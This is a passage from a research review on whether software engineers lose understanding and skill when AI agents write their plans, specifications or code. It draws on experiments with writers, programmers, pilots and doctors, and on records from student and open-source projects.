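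This seems at first to favour Faye's division of labour over spec-driven development. People who wrote an outline and received a draft felt the least ownership, and they were much like an engineer who writes a plan and has an agent code it. People who had help with the plan but wrote the essay themselves felt nearly as much ownership as people with no help, and they worked more like Faye.

However, no group in the comparison had the AI write both the outline and the draft, so no participant was in the position of an engineer who approves an agent's plan and then lets it write the code. Writers can also ignore outline suggestions more easily than a finished draft, and according to a machine-generated summary of *From Planning to Revision* (2026), participants often ignored the suggestions. If so, planning help may have reduced their ownership only slightly because they did most of the planning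 themselves.

Essays that the AI drafted from a person's own outline contained significantly more of the AI's ideas than essays whose writers had its help with planning. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online training module, reports that people who received a draft attributed 56.9% of its text and 26.9% of its ideas to the AI, although they had written the outline unaided. These are estimates by the participants, who may have found it hard to separate an idea from its wording. Still, an outline evidently leaves a good deal for whoever writes the draft to decide, as the rate limiter's specification did, so engineers who write a plan and delegate the code also delegate some of the planning.

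Some evidence from software suggests that writing a specification first is not enough to keep people's understanding high. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) followed student teams on a software course. Students who wrote the code without AI consistently understood it well. In some teams, comprehension fell when their use of AI during coding became very high. It then improved towards the end of the course whether or not teams used less AI, so heavy use did not do lasting damage. But this was not an experiment, and students who understood the code better may have felt less need for AI.

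### Feeling that work is one's own and understanding it

Studies of writing often measure ownership, the feeling that the work is one's own. People can feel ownership of work they can't explain, so lower ownership in the essay experiment is not direct evidence of lower understanding. Ownership and understanding sometimes decline together. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an experiment with 54 participants, those who wrote essays with a language model felt less ownership and were significantly less able to quote from what they had written. But quoting tests memory, and someone could forget the wording of an argument they still understood.

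In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Some felt that work they had only approved wasn't theirs. One described the experience as "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge", and approving a plan can be like that too. Another barely understood the codebase an AI had helped produce and did not feel responsible for maintaining it.

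But people can also feel they own work that they could not have done themselves. Only 42% of respondents were sure that, without AI, they could have completed the task that felt like their own, compared with 63% for the task that didn't. Some had used AI to illustrate their own books and were proud of the result because the vision was theirs. Similarly, an engineer who decided exactly how a password reset should work for customers might feel like its author but be unable to repair the token system. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so the percentages may not apply to other people.

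Editing can also make people overestimate their own contribution. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes an experiment in which 81 people edited AI drafts to sound more like themselves. The edited drafts remained much closer to the model's style than to each person's own, but participants thought the drafts sounded just as much like them as their unassisted writing did. Similarly, an engineer who rewords two steps of an agent's eight-step plan could believe they designed the feature.

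Ownership is still worth measuring because it may affect what people do. An experiment by Chi and colleagues, reported in the same module, comes unusually close to comparing people who write a plan with people who receive one. Participants either wrote personal goals from their own reflections or retyped goals that an AI had written from those reflections. The AI's goals were much better, but two weeks later 72.8% of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who had retyped the AI's. Ownership accounted for about a third of the difference. This result concerns motivation, and people can be committed to a plan they don't understand well. Motivation also matters less while an agent is carrying out the plan, though it may matter more a year later, when somebody has to volunteer to fix the feature.

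The order in which people and AI contribute also seems to affect how much ownership people feel. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues with 269 professionals, people who wrote a draft and then used AI to improve it felt as much ownership as those who worked without AI. People who copied the AI's text felt much less. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for writing mental health support messages, one participant felt most ownership when they wrote a response first and had the AI strengthen it. Two others felt that they were just cleaning up the AI's text. An engineer could likewise draft first, by sketching a plan before seeing the agent's and then asking the agent to find problems with it. Drafting first seems to preserve writers' sense of ownership, but we don't know whether it would preserve an engineer's understanding.

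### What carries over from prose to code

In software too, people probably overlook errors in a plausible plan and find it hard to separate planning from execution. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known theory of writing in which people move back and forth between planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing them. As in Naur's account of programming, people who stop after the outline miss the decisions that come up later.

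The results on ownership are less likely to apply to engineers, because much of what writers value is their own voice. Reza and colleagues interviewed 15 writers and found that creative writers mainly wanted control over wording and revision, whereas writers more concerned with content, such as academics, cared most about planning. Engineers probably resemble the academics, since few would mind an agent choosing a variable name. An AI draft may therefore reduce engineers' sense of ownership less than it reduced the essay writers', and an AI plan may reduce it more. If so, the essay experiment supports Faye's approach less than it first seems to.

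People also have more chances to discover a bad plan in software than in an essay, which produces no error messages. If an agent's plan refers to a database table that doesn't exist, the code will fail and the agent will probably correct it. Tests help less with a decision that works as intended but is wrong for the users, such as leaving a thief logged in after the owner resets the password. The reviewer has to notice that kind of mistake, much as the participants had to notice a missing step in the plan for the council minutes.

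Noticing it is likely to be harder in software. Ghosh and colleagues' participants could check each plan against a source of fewer than 1,000 words, while an engineer may have to check one against thousands of files. The plan also may not explain the design. Of the 85 plan files in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, most from a single project, 54 had sections on implementation steps but only 26 had sections on architecture and design. An engineer could learn from a plan without a design section that the agent will edit the shared login code, and approve it without learning why the request limit belongs there.

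## Evidence that skills fail to form or fade under automation

Engineers who approve plans for years without studying them could also fail to develop general engineering skills, or lose the ones they have. Researchers have recently tested how well programmers learn something new while using AI. Others have tested whether pilots and doctors lose established skills when a machine takes over part of their work.

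### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment that produced the 17% gap mentioned earlier. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, who knew Python but had never used Trio. Trio is a library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database. Engineers have to learn new libraries throughout their careers.

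Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. They had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and to fetch records and handle the error when one was missing. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a full solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. They had to find bugs, read code and answer questions about concepts.

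People who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who worked without it averaged 67% (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, including seven or more years of programming. AI users did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

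The widest gap was on the debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more bugs. The median participant had three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors were typos, but people learned how Trio works from others. For example, Trio programmers have to write "await" before certain function calls, and Python gives a warning if it is missing. A programmer who pastes in correct code never sees this warning, so they don't have to find out what it means.

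This explanation supports the view that engineers learn from coding and debugging at least as much as from planning. The experiment could not test planning, because Shen and Tamkin supplied the design of each program along with some of the code. They also left code-writing questions out of the quiz and required no design work in it, so a person could score 67% and still be bad at choosing a data model.

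The pilot studies for the experiment also show how difficult it is to test people without AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. An employer who wants to know what its engineers can do without AI would need similar precautions.

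### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
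| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The best scores came from people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. Those who delegated everything without asking questions scored less than half as high. These results may not show that programmers can safely delegate coding as long as they ask good questions afterwards.

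The table doesn't establish that the way people used the assistant caused the differences in their scores. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who had the assistant, but participants chose how to use it. As in the web game experiment, some people may have asked for more help because they were already lost, while those who knew something about asynchronous programming could get by with a few questions about concepts. The highest-scoring group also had only two people. When Kazemitabaar and colleagues assigned students to different ways of engaging with an AI's code, the gains in skill were small and inconsistent.

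In a smaller finding, people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. Typing probably teaches little by itself, but these people also chose their own method, so this comparison has the same problem.

Only 16 of the 25 AI users with usable recordings ever asked for code; the other nine consulted the assistant as they might a patient colleague. The 17-point gap therefore measures the effect of having an assistant available. Handing over all the work could have a larger effect. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less work from the user. This is plausible, but their study didn't test it.

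### What students remembered two days later

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the tasks. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, September 2026) reported an experiment with a second test 48 hours later. Computer science students, most of them in their first two years of programming, had 30 minutes to complete three short C functions. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others Google with its AI features turned off. The analysis covers 55 students.

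| | With ChatGPT | With web search only |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users remembered less because they had learned less to begin with. After two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 other students.

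In experiments on the generation effect, the advantage of producing an answer tends to grow with time. Bergh and Vassar found no clear sign of this, but their follow-up came only two days later, and the students knew to expect it. The students also answered the same ten questions both times, so the first attempt may have helped everyone remember.

ChatGPT users spent about 16 minutes on the tasks and the other students about 24. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that the other students may have remembered more because they thought harder, or just because they spent longer looking at the problems. If time is the reason, an engineer could use some of the time an agent saves to study its work and lose little. About half of the ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions and accepted the answer, and the rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check it. Bergh and Vassar did not compare these two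 ways of using ChatGPT.

The recall questions mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions. A low score could therefore mean that a student had learned less C, which is a failure to form a skill, or just that they had forgotten a program they would never need again.

Other experiments have found no significant loss. Bergh and Vassar cite one in which beginners learning Python wrote better code with AI and did not retain significantly less, either immediately or a week later. They also cite a meta-analysis of AI tools in programming education, in which students with AI worked faster and scored higher on their tasks but did not learn significantly more. Overall, AI seems to help people complete programming tasks much more reliably than it helps them learn, and in some settings they clearly learn less.

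### Skills that never formed and skills that faded

Nobody in either experiment is known to have lost a skill. The professional programmers had never used Trio, so those who used AI had no knowledge of it to lose, but they learned less than they might have.

Some of the literature blurs the difference between skills that fail to form and skills that fade. Shen and Tamkin describe their result as an "erosion" of skills. Mehra and colleagues argue that developers' unused skills gradually deteriorate, and cite Shen and Tamkin's quiz as part of their evidence. But lower quiz scores among people learning a library for the first time are not evidence that an engineer with ten years of experience will forget how to design a database.

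To show atrophy, researchers would have to repeatedly test engineers who already have the skill, without AI assistance. They would also need to test similar engineers who kept planning by hand, since scores can change for other reasons, such as a new job or familiarity with the test. Shen and Tamkin recommend that researchers measure skills over longer periods inside real companies.

For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at several leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. They did not search software engineering conferences, where a study of programmers would be more likely to appear.

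Experienced engineers can also fail to form new skills. An engineer who has an agent handle every new library, database and programming language may be as good as ever with the technology of ten years ago but unable to work unaided with what the company uses now. Colleagues might well call this engineer rusty, but practising old skills would not help much, because the engineer never learned the new ones.

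### Where planning falls among automated tasks

Research on older kinds of automation is useful here only if it covers the kind of work that engineers delegate. The widely used scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts this work into four stages.

| Stage | In a hospital, a machine might | In software, an agent might |
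|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Alert a doctor to abnormal symptoms | Find the code and error messages behind a slow login page |
| Information analysis | Combine the symptoms into a diagnosis | Work out that one database query causes the delay |
| Decision and action selection | Recommend a treatment | Plan how to fix the query |
| Action implementation | Deliver a drug through a pump | Edit the code and run the tests |

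Planning belongs mainly to the third stage. Each stage can be automated to different levels. At a low level of decision automation, a machine offers a person several options. At a higher level, it chooses one and proceeds unless the person objects, and at the highest, it acts without the person's input. Faye uses a low level when he has a model suggest several architectures. Plan approval is a higher level because the agent usually presents one plan. An engineer who writes a spec and delegates the code has automated the fourth stage and, as the rate limiter example showed, some of the third.

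A meta-analysis discussed by Jamieson and Skraaning covered 18 experiments that compared people's performance at different degrees of automation, on tasks such as air traffic control and industrial monitoring. It ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely that ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 (performance always got worse with more automation) to +1 (it always got better). The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

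The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems for gathering and analysing information with systems that also helped to choose or carry out an action. The averages in those experiments were +0.68 and −0.90. The meta-analysis attributes this to the generation effect, in which people who choose the actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation and so cope better when they have to take over.

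If so, this supports the fourth step of the argument for planning, that people give up most of their understanding when they delegate the decisions. But the −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Judging by the published results for each experiment, only two of the six measured how well people coped after a breakdown. Some of the more automated systems may also have carried out the actions they chose, in which case participants lost practice in doing as well as deciding.

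Most participants in the 18 experiments were students using simulations, and the researchers measured how well they took over from a machine they had just been supervising. This mostly required catching up with a situation they hadn't been following closely, so they were more like engineers who have lost track of one codebase than engineers who have forgotten how to program.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept the meta-analysis's selection of studies as reasonable. They doubt that results of this kind can predict how people will perform with a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. A large codebase is complex in this sense. The meta-analysis gives engineers a reason to be more careful about delegating decisions than about delegating searches, but a company can't use it to determine how much of its planning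 to delegate.

### Airline pilots without their flight computers

Airline pilots have spent much of their careers supervising automation, so they are a better group for studying whether skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Nearly three-quarters of those hours were in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and works out when to turn towards the next point.

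Most of the pilots could still fly by hand. While approaching the airport area without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed off one of 48 assigned courses and missed five of 48 altitudes by more than 300 feet. With full automation, they strayed off no courses and missed one altitude by that much. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without these aids. The pilots did worse in the hurried moments after abandoning a landing, when speed errors were common in one of the test conditions.

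They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and track their position on a printed chart. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, so they still knew how the equipment worked. But four failed to set the final course towards the runway, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors that Casner and colleagues recorded.

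The pilots also struggled to diagnose faulty instruments. When the altimeter developed a lag, all of them said something was wrong, but 12 still drifted from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues infer that the pilots' thinking skills had faded through disuse, but they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at these tasks. A better-controlled experiment from 1971, which Casner and colleagues describe, supports their interpretation. Researchers trained pilots to a high standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills held up well, but the ability to remember procedures and keep track of a flight had declined significantly.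 However, these pilots had not flown at all, which is a more extreme interruption than supervising a computer.

The results on hand-flying are also disputed. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots perform five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone, and they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five. They nevertheless believed that their skills were good, which is a reason to distrust people's own opinion of how well they have kept their skills. Casner and colleagues may have reached a different result partly because they counted only fairly large deviations.

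Attention may explain why some pilots did worse than others. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those who reported more mind-wandering made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and so had lost the skill. But they may equally have made the errors because they were distracted that day.

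The pilots' results may mean that engineers will remember a programming language's syntax for longer than they remember how to design a system or trace a fault, although the pilots weren't designing anything. They were following a published procedure and trying to keep track of their place in it, which is closer to supervising an agent through a 20-step plan than to writing the plan. They also had to do it immediately, in the air, at an airport most of them had never visited, while software engineers usually have more time.

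### Eight weeks of automated flight planning

Flight planning is a closer parallel to delegated software planning. For *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) interviewed six pilots about how they plan a flight, and the pilots identified calculation and estimation as the skills most likely to fade. Software can work out the heading, flight time and fuel, but the pilots thought that people needed to learn to do this by hand first. Someone with a rough figure in mind notices when the software's answer is absurd, perhaps because of a mistyped distance.

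Volz then taught 59 students with no flying experience to do these calculations with a circular slide rule that pilots use. She trained each student until they got everything right on a practice test. They came back every two weeks for five sessions in total. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In between, one group kept using the slide rule, one used an app that did the calculations, and one alternated between the two.

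| Sessions 2 to 4 | Students who finished | First session, correct | Last session, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| With the app | 16 | 77% | 37% |

Students who had used the app lost 40 percentage points, twice as many as those who had practised by hand, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). They also found the last session harder work than the first. The alternating group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

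Unlike the study of airline pilots, this experiment had a comparison group and a measure of everyone's initial skill at the task. The evidence is still fairly weak. About a third of the difference between the hand and app groups came from the app group's higher starting score. With groups this small, the gap between their final scores of 50% and 37% is probably too small to rule out chance. Even the students who calculated by hand every time got worse after the first session, possibly because Volz never told them which answers were wrong.

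She also had no group that did nothing between the first and last sessions, and such students might have forgotten just as much as the app users. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that using the app damaged anyone's skill. It suggests that using the app did not give students practice in the method, and that they forgot it much as they would have during an eight-week break.

This finding is useful to engineers because supporters of delegation sometimes assume that reviewing plans all day keeps a person in practice at planning. But the students only typed numbers into an app and copied out the results. An engineer who reads an agent's plan closely and challenges it gets more practice than the students did, while one who approves it with a keypress may get less.

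The parallel is looser in other ways. Flight planning in this experiment meant applying a fixed method to get one correct answer, whereas a password reset has several good designs and the hard part is choosing between them. The students had also learned the method very recently. People generally forget a newly learned procedure faster than one they have used for years, so the 40-point drop can't be used to predict how much skill a senior engineer would lose in two months. A junior engineer who learned to design data models in a course and then started a job where agents do it would be in much the same position as the students.

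### Doctors after the introduction of AI

The study of skilled professionals that comes closest to present-day AI is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

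*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (August 2025), reported results from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before.

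This study had a baseline, and its participants were practising doctors rather than beginners. If the fall was real, it was fast. However, the study had no comparison with centres that hadn't introduced AI, so something else that changed during those months may explain the fall. The patients before and after were also different people, and detection depends heavily on who is examined. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients could have contributed.

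It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues conclude only that AI may have had a negative effect on the doctors' "behaviour". Doctors used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may search less carefully when it is off, even though they could still find the adenomas if they tried. A reminder to search carefully might solve that problem, but it wouldn't restore a lost skill.

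The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal". Researchers will need to understand why the results differ before they can conclude that AI generally makes doctors worse at colonoscopy.

The AI in the Polish centres helped doctors notice things and left them to decide what to do, so it belonged to the early stages of automation. The study is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people stop planning. It is more relevant to engineers who review code or plans with an AI that points out likely errors. If they react as the doctors may have, they will look less carefully for mistakes when the AI is unavailable, and perhaps also for the kinds of mistakes it doesn't flag.

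### How much practice a skill needs

Casner and colleagues report that US rules let pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, provided they carry no passengers. For flying on instruments, which demands more thinking, the limit is six months. The 1971 experiment influenced this kind of rule. Its researchers concluded that hand-eye skills, once learned thoroughly, last well with occasional practice, but that thinking skills need more frequent practice however well they were learned. If that also applies to software, long experience will protect senior engineers' design skills less than many of them might hope.

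It is hard to say how often an engineer would have to practise. The alternating students in Volz's experiment calculated by hand every four weeks and still lost 36 percentage points, but they were beginners and got no feedback. Engineers who plan by hand usually get feedback from failed tests and from colleagues who object.

The content of the practice matters too. Some of the airline pilots said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their regular training, but they handled the simulated failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures. Engineers who rehearse the same outage every year could likewise be no better prepared for a different one.

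The alternative is to get more practice out of supervision. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots follow the computer's work more actively, but note that people find it hard to concentrate on a machine that seldom fails. The pilots Volz interviewed had a simpler habit of estimating the answer themselves and then comparing it with the software's. An engineer can make the same comparison by sketching a plan before reading the agent's. If the plans differ, the engineer has either found a mistake or learned something about the system.

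## What project records show about who writes specifications and plans

The claim that writing a specification preserves design knowledge applies only if a human writes it. Gonzalez suspected that an AI agent had written OpenAI's spec for Symphony, but could judge only by its style. Projects that keep their specs in a repository offer better evidence, because the commit history shows who saved each file and when, and sometimes which AI helped.

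### Who wrote the students' specifications

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students on an elective course about building software with AI agents. Each pair had one week to build and publish an application of its choice with at least 100,000 lines of code. Each part of the application needed a dated spec before its code existed. Students also had to save their prompts and label every commit with the agent that produced it and the spec it implemented. The course required them to use agents but had no rule about who should write the specs.

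The pairs produced 277 specs. Agents committed 191 of them (69%), and students declared three (1%) as handwritten. The other 83 (30%) had no declared origin.

| | Committed by an agent | No declared origin |
|---|---|---|
| Specs | 191 | 83 |
| Median length | 677 words | 197 words |
| Has criteria for checking the result | 91% | 73% |
| No commit implements it | 12% | 69% |

Agents probably also wrote many of the specs that don't name an agent as author. One team labelled none of its four specs, but its saved prompts show that an agent generated them from a one-paragraph description. Another team asked its agent for specs that would appear to date from the project's first day, then rewrote the repository's history to include them. That team supplied about a quarter of all the unlabelled specs.

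The agents' specs were longer and more complete, partly because one team left 13 of its own specs as unfilled placeholders. A thorough spec is therefore poor evidence that a person thought hard about the design. The 27 saved prompts that asked an agent for a spec had a median length of 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". One team used a single 66-word prompt to request a spec for every part of its application. Unless students had explained the details earlier in the session, the agent must have supplied most of the content.

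The specs also didn't guide much of the later work. Students revised only 12% of all specs, or about a sixth of those linked to any code, after starting to implement them. Only one spec explicitly replaced an earlier one, although the rules required a new spec at every change of direction. A week leaves little time for requirements to change, so students might revise a larger share of specs in a longer project.

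Only 39% of the lines that students added came from commits linked to an existing spec. This figure is distorted because all three teams that reached the 100,000-line target padded their totals with generated code that their applications never use. One of these teams linked 2% of its lines to a spec, which lowers the overall figure, and another linked 100%, which raises it. A link also shows only that a person or an agent named a spec in the commit, and the code may not be based on that spec.

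### What the students knew about their software

In the week after the deadline, 33 of the 36 students answered a survey. The median student claimed 50% of the project's ideas but only 20% of its code, and had read 30% of the agent's code before committing it. A third agreed that the spec was truly theirs, 27% agreed that the code was, and 48% thought the spec described the system they had wanted.

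They were less confident that they knew the code. Of the 33 students, 61% did not know where each feature was, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, and 55% could not change it without the agent. Some of the 58% may have been able to explain certain parts but not others. Since 55% also doubted that they could debug an error without help, some of those who could not change the code may have lacked the skill to change any application of this size, however well they understood it. The study also had no group that worked without agents.

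One student claimed 70% of the ideas in a project but none of the code, and had not read any of the code. An agent committed every spec in the project. The student may well have had good ideas, but a colleague looking for them in the repository would find only the agent's version.

### Reading the code and writing the spec

Pinto and colleagues then looked for what the students who knew their code better had in common. They used rank correlations, which are +1 if two measures put the students in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the orders are reversed.

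| Compared with self-reported knowledge of the code | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own programming | +0.60 |
| Share of the code the student claimed | +0.49 |
| Share of the agent's code the student read | +0.35 |
| Share of the ideas the student claimed | +0.22 |
| Share of the team's specs committed by an agent | −0.14 |
| Share of the team's commits made by an agent | −0.04 |

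Only the first three are statistically significant. Students who read more of the agent's code reported knowing it better, which agrees with the web game experiment, where more careful reviewers scored higher. But this correlation is barely significant, and Pinto and colleagues calculated 36 correlations without correcting for the number of tests. Strong programmers may also read more code and understand it more easily, which would produce the same pattern even if reading taught them little.

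The share of specs that agents committed had no detectable relation to students' knowledge. If engineers learn a design by writing the spec, students who left more specs to an agent should have known less, but these records can't test that well because almost nobody declared a handwritten spec. The recorded share ranges from none to all of a team's specs, but a low figure often means only that the team left out the labels. For example, the team whose agent generated all four specs counts as 0%, and the team with the backdated specs counts as 4%. The correlation therefore mostly compares agents' specs with specs of unknown origin.

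The figure also describes teams, although knowledge is individual, so both members of a pair get the same figure even if one worked closely on the specs and the other never opened them. With a small sample of 33 students, a correlation of −0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.46, which would be a substantial loss, to about +0.21. The real uncertainty is greater because partners worked on the same project and aren't fully independent cases.

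The survey is also limited because it covered the code, and nobody tested the students on the system's purpose and constraints, which supporters of specs mainly want engineers to remember. A student who could not find the code for cancelling a booking might still have been able to explain why the application allows late cancellations.

Comparing partners on the same project removes the effect of differences between projects. In 14 pairs, both members answered and one had made more commits than the other. In 10 of these pairs, the partner with more commits felt more ownership of the code. Across the 14 pairs, partners with more commits did not report knowing the code significantly better. People can feel more ownership of software without understanding it better, as they can with prose.

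To test the claim about specs, researchers would have to assign some pairs to write specs by hand and then question everyone about the design. Pinto and colleagues plan to have students draft their own specs the next time they teach the course, which should at least give the researchers some specs written by hand to study.

### The deadline and the line target

The assignment, which set a target of 100,000 lines, pushed students towards delegation. They spent a median of eight hours on it, so a typical pair would have had to read about 100 lines a minute to review that much, even if they did nothing else. Most teams produced far less, with a median of 11,115 lines, but several students still blamed the target for their lack of review. One recalled that "the project was slipping out of my control".

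Few employers set a target like this, and professionals usually expect to maintain what they build, so the survey percentages are probably worse than an ordinary software team would report. The way students cut corners is more likely to carry over to professionals, who also have deadlines. The students were least likely to follow rules that depended on their own discipline, such as saving prompts and linking code to specs. Storey's students also didn't record their reasons when they were in a hurry.

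A slower course had a more encouraging result. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* covers 14 students in four teams, who spent about two months on their applications. The recommended workflow had agents generate the plans, but instructors interviewed each student weekly and scored how well they could explain the code they had committed. These scores are better evidence than students' own opinions of what they know. When scores fell in the ninth week, the instructors gave feedback to the weaker students, and scores recovered a week later. The interviews may have caused the recovery, but there was no comparison class without them.

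The four teams also used AI for different parts of the work. One hardly used it to investigate or plan but relied on it for coding and debugging, which is close to what supporters of human-written specs recommend. Its comprehension scores fell in the same week as those of two teams that used AI for planning as well. Only the team that used AI least kept consistently high scores. Each team had only three or four students, so this may be chance, and the first team may have done little planning of any kind. This is still weak evidence against the idea that engineers can protect their understanding of the code just by doing the planning themselves.

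### Specifications outside the classroom

Experienced developers also have agents write their specs. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. Nearly all of them had agents draft their specs. The practitioners supplied the goal and reviewed the draft, and wrote specs themselves mainly for their most uncertain work. This exception makes sense if people write a spec to find out what they want.

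An agent's draft can still contain a person's decisions. Several practitioners said that reading the agent's draft helped them see what they had not yet settled, and one reads each draft asking "is that what I want?" An engineer who does this and then rewrites the draft is planning with the agent. Other practitioners skimmed their specs or had a second agent review them. The commit may look identical in all these cases, so counts of who committed a spec only roughly indicate who did the thinking.

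Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 36,890 specs from 266 popular and active repositories on GitHub. Nearly all the specs (98.3%) have one recorded author. That figure doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote a spec, because an engineer who commits an agent's draft under their own name is recorded as its author. In 63% of the repositories, only one person has ever committed a change to a spec. People left 545 comments on specific lines of the specs, but only 112 of those started a discussion. Bots left more than twice as many comments as people did. Colleagues may have read the specs without commenting, or discussed them in a meeting, but the repositories contain little sign that specs spread knowledge beyond the person who committed them.

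Projects with better specs seem to need fewer bug fixes. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specs, plans and task lists in 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, such as completeness and consistency. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top-scoring third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 in the bottom third, so project size and organisation may explain both the better specs and the lower share of fixes. Claudino and colleagues also did not establish who wrote each spec. A high score could reflect a careful engineer or a capable agent, since agents wrote the more complete specs in the student projects.

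### What plan files contain

Plans are harder to study than specs because so few people commit them. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* covers 85 plan files, 64 of which were committed by a single developer in one Salesforce project. Who wrote the plans is again uncertain. Commits credited an AI as co-author for 27 files, but an agent may also have drafted many of the other 58, since agents normally draft the plans in these tools.

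The files contain more instructions than reasons.

| Kind of section | Files that have it, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 |
| Files and locations | 46 |
| Testing and validation | 40 |
| Architecture and design | 26 |
| Design constraints and decisions | 21 |

No plan was mainly about clarifying requirements or comparing possible designs. The most common sections cover what to do, where to do it and how to check it, which an engineer can usually recover later from the code, the tests and the commit. A plan to put the password reset's request limit in the shared login code would add little to the repository unless it also gave the reason. If these files are typical, a team that archives its agents' plans will have a good record of the work but will be missing much of the reasoning behind the design.

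Counting sections may underestimate how much design knowledge the plans hold, because a step can include the reason for a decision. In one plan, the team had to prove that its new automated testing setup worked before retiring the old one, so a later reader could tell why both had been running at once. An engineer may also have learned a lot from arguing with the agent about a plan, even if none of the argument was recorded in the file.

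### How specifications go out of date

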